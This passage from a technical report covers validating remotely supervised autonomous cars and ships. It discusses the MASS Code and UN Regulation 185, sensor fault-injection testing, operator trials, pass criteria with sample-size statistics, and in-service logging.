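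The 30-second limit addresses the hotline failure in San Francisco. The two-minute limit applies only to sending the instruction, and a car stuck in traffic may take much longer to leave. The safety case also has to cover response times for remote assistance. The DMV would learn much more if it asked for the times expected in a city-wide surge as well as on an ordinary day.

Germany now permits remotely driven vehicles on public roads. Brettin and colleagues report that a company must define the conditions in which its vehicles will operate, including place, time, network coverage, weather and traffic. It must also equip them with a function that performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, but the regulation doesn't specify how. A more explicit British standard, BSI Flex 1886, calls for enough self-driving capability on board to perform the manoeuvre safely when the remote connection fails. According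 to the standard, stopping in a straight line will often be risky.

For ships, IMO's MASS Code covers manning in sections 5.9 and 6.4.2 and chapter 14, and connectivity in chapter 17. A designer can compare the operational envelope's connectivity limits with measurements of connectivity along the route, and mark the stretches where an operator can supervise the ship but not steer it.

The Code's provisions on fatigue, and on time to build situational awareness before a watch, also affect how many operators a centre needs. Suppose a centre looks after 12 ships, and each needs an operator for two hours a day while it enters port. That is 24 hours of work a day, or an average of one operator busy at any time. But if five ships arrive on the same high tide, two have to wait even with three operators on duty. If each operator first needs 15 minutes to study the ship and its surroundings, the first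 three ships occupy the operators for two and a quarter hours.

Ships have an advantage here because the centre can use tide tables to stagger their arrivals. It can also have ships wait in open water if they can hold position for long enough. A power cut at the centre is harder to plan for because all 12 ships lose their operators at once. Waymo spreads its assistants over four sites partly for this reason. A shipping company with a second centre would need enough trained people there to take over the ships that can't wait.

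## Testing people and machine together, and watching them in service

A shipping company can find out whether its second control centre works by switching off the first one during a drill. Sensor failures are harder to test this way, because a realistic failure can endanger people, and operators behave differently when they know one is coming. It makes sense to test in five stages, starting where a failure can't hurt anyone.

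| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated sensor faults | Which faults the software misses, over thousands of runs | Faults nobody modelled; how people respond |
| Hardware tests with injected faults | Whether the real alarms, backups and fallbacks work when connected | Behaviour in real traffic and weather |
| Simulator trials with operators | How many ordinary people respond correctly in time | The effect of months without a failure |
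| Supervised operation | Nuisance alerts, gaps in radio coverage, conditions missing from the envelope | What would have happened without the supervisor |
| Limited service | Real workload and response times | Surges across a large fleet; very rare failures |

### Injecting faults

*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a method for cars that combine cameras with lidar. The researchers modelled 16 types of camera fault and 8 types of lidar fault. Eleven are "active" faults, caused by damage or malfunction inside the sensor, and 13 are "passive" faults, caused by the surroundings. For example, a bumpy road can tilt a camera or knock it out of position, and strong light can overexpose the picture.

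Researchers injected sensor faults into Baidu's Apollo driving software in simulated traffic. Each fault has settings, such as the angle of tilt, and trying every value would take too long, so a search program used earlier runs to pick settings more likely to cause a safety violation. It also compared runs with and without the fault to rule out violations that would have happened anyway. The search found faults that led to violations, and the researchers checked their findings on a real Apollo vehicle.

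The study is good evidence that combining two kinds of sensor doesn't by itself make a car tolerant of faults. It can't show how often such failures would happen on the road, because the program searched for bad cases. The study also tested only the driving software, so it leaves open whether a person could have helped.

A newer toolkit, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), adds radar and includes combinations, such as a lidar scanning fault in fog. Its lidar routines delete echoes, add false ones, weaken them or shift the whole picture, as a loose mounting would. They mark the false points so that testers can identify them. The published examples apply severe faults to single frames from a recorded drive. Recordings are easy to corrupt, but the recorded car drives on even if the software brakes. They suit tests of whether the software detects a fault. Testing whether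 the vehicle stops in time requires a simulation that responds to its actions.

In the hardware stage, engineers unplug cables, freeze images and delay messages on the real computers. If someone had unplugged the satellite antenna in a test of the *Royal Majesty*'s bridge system, they could have discovered that the autopilot ignored the invalid-data marker. Engineers have to introduce the fault at the sensor. Boeing's tests of the 737 MAX did not do this, so they left out most of the alarms that a sensor fault would trigger.

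### Operators who don't expect the fault

Volunteers who know that a fault is coming watch for it, have the procedure fresh in mind and assume that the first odd reading is the planned fault. Real operators may have had no failure for months, and may first suspect that the display is wrong. Even volunteers who aren't warned will expect a second fault after the first.

Suppose 40 operators each face ten faults. Thirty-two of them (80 per cent) respond correctly to the first fault, and 353 of the 360 responses to the other nine (98 per cent) are correct. The combined rate of 385 out of 400, or 96 per cent, would pass a 95 per cent target, even though one operator in five responded wrongly to the first fault, the only one that resembles service.

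A better trial gives each operator an ordinary shift with the usual number of vehicles and one fault at an unpredictable time. The organisers can truthfully describe the session as a study of control-room work and explain the fault afterwards. Participants should be ordinary operators, including some on night shifts, not the engineers who designed the display. With 59 operators at three hours each, the trial would be expensive but feasible, taking 177 hours of simulator time, or about 22 eight-hour days.

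Section 9.12.2 of IMO's MASS Code calls for remote operators to take an active part in validation, in "real-case scenarios", before the ship gets its certificates. This helps because operators notice practical problems that engineers miss. However, an operator who has spent weeks helping to fix the alerts can no longer be surprised by them, so a company needs one group to help improve the system and a fresh group for the final trial.

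### Pass criteria and sample sizes

A reviewer can check a criterion only if it has a number, a starting point for the clock and a definition of success. For the hypothetical ferry that loses its lidar in fog, with 150 seconds before it must begin to stop, the criteria might be:

| Measure | How to count it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Detection time | From the injected fault to the ferry's internal warning | Over 2 seconds in fewer than 1 in 100 runs |
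| Missed failures | Runs with no warning before the ferry reaches the hazard | Fewer than 1 in 100 |
| Operator response | Operators who choose a safe action within 150 seconds | At least 95 per cent |
| Fallback | Runs in which the ferry fails to stop and hold position when nobody answers | Fewer than 1 in 100 |

"Safe action" also needs a definition. Here it could mean stopping, returning to the quay at one knot or calling the guide boat, but silencing the alarm wouldn't count. The developer should also set a limit on false alerts, because a detector that constantly raises the alarm would pass the first two tests.

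How many trials does a limit of 1 in 100 take? If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 100, the developer needs enough trials that a system failing at exactly that rate would get through them only 5 per cent of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

That means 299 trials without a single failure. A plan can also allow for a few failures if it includes more trials:

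| Failures allowed | Trials to show a rate below 1 in 100 | Trials to show a rate below 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 59 |
| 1 | 473 | 93 |
| 2 | 628 | 124 |

The shortest plan, 299 trials with no failures allowed, often rejects good systems. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 trials has a failure rate a tenth of the limit, yet it has only a 74 per cent chance of passing. With 628 trials and two failures allowed, that chance rises to about 97 per cent.

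The developer has to choose the plan before starting. If a team plans for 299 trials but extends testing to 473 after one failure, hoping to pass under the second row, a system that fails exactly 1 time in 100 would have a 7.6 per cent chance of passing, above the intended maximum of 5 per cent.

Each kind of fault needs its own trials, because a thousand successes with a cut cable don't show how well the system handles fog. For the 24 fault types in the Apollo study, 299 runs each would come to 7,176 for a single use case. A simulator can run that many, but human trials can't come close. Giving thirty operators ten faults each doesn't produce 300 independent trials, since a person who misreads the display once will probably misread it again.

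A target of 95 per cent is therefore more realistic for people, with an automatic fallback to cover the rest. If operators fail in 5 per cent of cases and the fallback fails in 1 per cent of those, both fail in one case in 2,000, provided that they don't share a weakness, such as relying on the same camera.

### Approval steps and provisional certificates

The MASS Code sets out five approval steps for ships:

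1. **Preliminary design development:** the company submits its concept of operations and a high-level risk assessment.
2. **Preliminary design approval:** it adds a full risk assessment, a summary of who does what, and a plan for verification and validation.
3. **Testing:** it carries out the plan, through simulation and other methods.
4. **Final approval:** it shows that the results meet the agreed requirements.
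5. **Operation:** it keeps to any conditions that came with the approval.

The steps may overlap. The test plan should cover incorrect and unexpected inputs, including their order and timing, as well as how the ship responds to faults and its fallback states. Simulation can provide some of the evidence but "should not replace full-scale testing".

A ship has to sail to complete those tests, but it normally needs a certificate to sail. The Code therefore allows provisional certificates for the ship and its control centre. A national authority may issue them for a particular period and area once individual systems have passed their tests and it has accepted any simulation results. Under the Code, the tests should also have extra protection, such as a different mode of operation from the final design. For example, a ship designed to run uncrewed might sail with a crew at first.

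The Code sets no number of trials or pass rate, and leaves the criteria to the company and the authority. The best place for them is the test plan, because the authority approves it at step 2, before anyone knows the results.

Supervised operation at sea or on the road will produce few real failures. If a lidar fails once in 1,000 hours on average, there is a 61 per cent chance that it won't fail at all in 500 hours of trials. The crew can switch off one radar in open water to simulate a failure, but they can't responsibly do it in a crowded harbour. Their interventions also prevent failures that the trial would otherwise have revealed. After each intervention, engineers should run the recorded situation through a simulator to estimate what the remote operator and the fallback would have achieved without the crew.

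### The UN regulation on automated driving

The UN's new rules for automated driving consist of two parallel texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale. According to UNECE, it covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a separate agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country in that agreement is expected to begin incorporating the text into its own rules, or explain in writing why it can't.

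Regulation No. 185 isn't in force yet. UN News reported in June 2026 that it would take effect in roughly a month, but a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. It will take effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them object. This fits the January 2027 date that a UN official gave in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

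Manufacturers will need an auditable safety management system, credible test methods and a safety case. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes the safety case as a structure of claims, arguments and evidence. For example, a manufacturer might claim that losing the front lidar doesn't lead to a collision, and argue that the car detects the loss within a second and slows to a speed its other sensors can support. The evidence would be the fault-injection results.

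The system has to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises draft guidance under which manufacturers explain how they apply this benchmark, with no single method presumed better. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, supported the global text but objected that nobody can yet measure such a benchmark and that the draft didn't specify how many scenarios or how much validation would be "sufficient". Carmakers have an interest in lighter rules, but the criticism is fair, because two manufacturers could submit safety cases with the same structure, one with 20 trials per fault and the other with 600.

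After launch, manufacturers must monitor performance continuously and report "critical" and "significant" occurrences, and each vehicle must record safety-relevant data. The Alliance thought the draft's reporting thresholds were too broad, because "medical attention" could include someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy. Minor reports like that would add paperwork, but a regulator can filter them out, while narrower thresholds could exclude reports that it has no way to recover.

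The more worrying gap is that the draft required manufacturers to report a vehicle that failed to reach its fallback state, called a mitigated risk condition in the UN texts, but not one that reached it by stopping in an unsafe place. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that SAE made this point in April. Under that wording, a robotaxi that stopped in front of a fire engine could count as a successful fallback.

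Work on a second phase has begun. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a September 2026 paper in which the UK identified requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment rule, and vice versa. In another paper, the UK raises possible requirements for vehicles whose expected remote support doesn't arrive. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety group want drivers to respond appropriately before the system treats them as engaged. All three would help with problems people have already had.

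### What to log, and when to narrow the envelope

The log should include every takeover request, late or wrong response, false alert, lost link, exit from the operational envelope and use of a fallback state. These counts should be reported as rates, such as per hour in fog or per harbour entry, because ten late responses in 20 requests are more serious than ten in 2,000.

The MASS Code calls for records detailed enough to reconstruct the ship's operations, including remote operations and automated decisions. But it allows companies to delete them after as little as 30 days, which is too short to compare one winter with the next or to investigate a fault discovered months later.

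The company should decide before launch which results will narrow the envelope. Otherwise, managers will have to make that decision with paying customers waiting and a plausible excuse for each bad result. A ferry company might adopt these rules:

| Result in service | Action |
|---|---|
| One silent failure, discovered afterwards | Stop operating in those conditions until the detector passes new tests |
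| One failure to reach the fallback state | Suspend the service |
| 16 or more late or wrong responses in 200 takeover requests | Give each operator fewer ferries, or remove the use case with the most failures |

The third rule allows for chance. If the operators' true failure rate is 5 per cent, 200 requests will produce ten failures on average, and 16 or more only about 4 per cent of the time. Sixteen failures are therefore a good reason to act, even before anyone knows the cause. The first two rules apply after a single event, because one such event can kill people.

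Changes to the system require new analysis. A software update can affect any fault response, so the developer should rerun the whole set of simulated faults. A new model of camera also needs hardware tests and new detection ranges. Changing an alert's colour or sound, as Tesla did when it removed a chime, can affect how quickly people respond, so the developer should test the change with a new group of operators.

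Staffing changes are easy to overlook because no equipment changes. In an example from the MASS Code, a control centre approved for one ship takes on a second, and the authority may need to review the assumptions behind the approval. The operators' maximum response time (T_MR), for instance, may be longer.

### Under-reporting and disengagement counts

Logs omit failures that nothing detected. Staff also don't report events that seem too minor or might get them into trouble. The hospital carts in Trondheim had far more emergency stops than reported incidents. Gaps in Tesla's data made it hard to identify relevant crashes.

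Comparing two independent sources gives a rough estimate of how many problems both missed. Suppose operators report 40 sensor problems, a review of maintenance records finds 60, and 24 appear on both lists. The review found 24 of the operators' 40, or 60 per cent. If it also found 60 per cent of all problems, there were about 100 in total. The two lists contain 76 different problems between them, so about 24 are on neither. The true number is probably higher, because both lists are likely to include dramatic failures and omit subtle ones.

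A common measure for cars on test is the disengagement count, the number of times that the automation or a safety driver ends automated driving. It is easy to collect and can help engineers find faults, but it is a poor measure of safety because it also rises when the route is harder or the driver is more cautious. A company can lower its count by telling drivers to intervene later, which makes testing more dangerous. The count also omits failures that neither the car nor the driver detects.

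Near misses are more informative. In another paper that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the European Commission tested possible warning signs of a crash on a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. Both measures could reveal a problem before anyone is hurt, but if a sensor fails to detect the vehicle ahead, neither would help much unless the measurement came from a different sensor.

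### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer should be able to find the answer to each of these questions in the submitted documents, with evidence:

- Does every function have exactly one controller in every state of the envelope, including states with a failed sensor?
- Do the critical scenarios include silent failures, common-cause failures and an alert that nobody answers?
- Does each scenario that relies on a person have a T_DL longer than T_MR, and do the figures come from measurements that include slow responders?
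- Did the testers inject each fault at the sensor, with all the alarms that would follow?
- Did ordinary operators face the fault without warning, and does the report give their first responses separately?
- Did the developer fix the pass criteria and the number of trials before testing?
- Can the vehicle reach a fallback state on every part of the route without its operator or its link, and how long does that state stay safe?
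- Can the control room cope if one event affects the whole fleet?
- Which results in service will narrow the envelope, and who has the authority to do it the same day?
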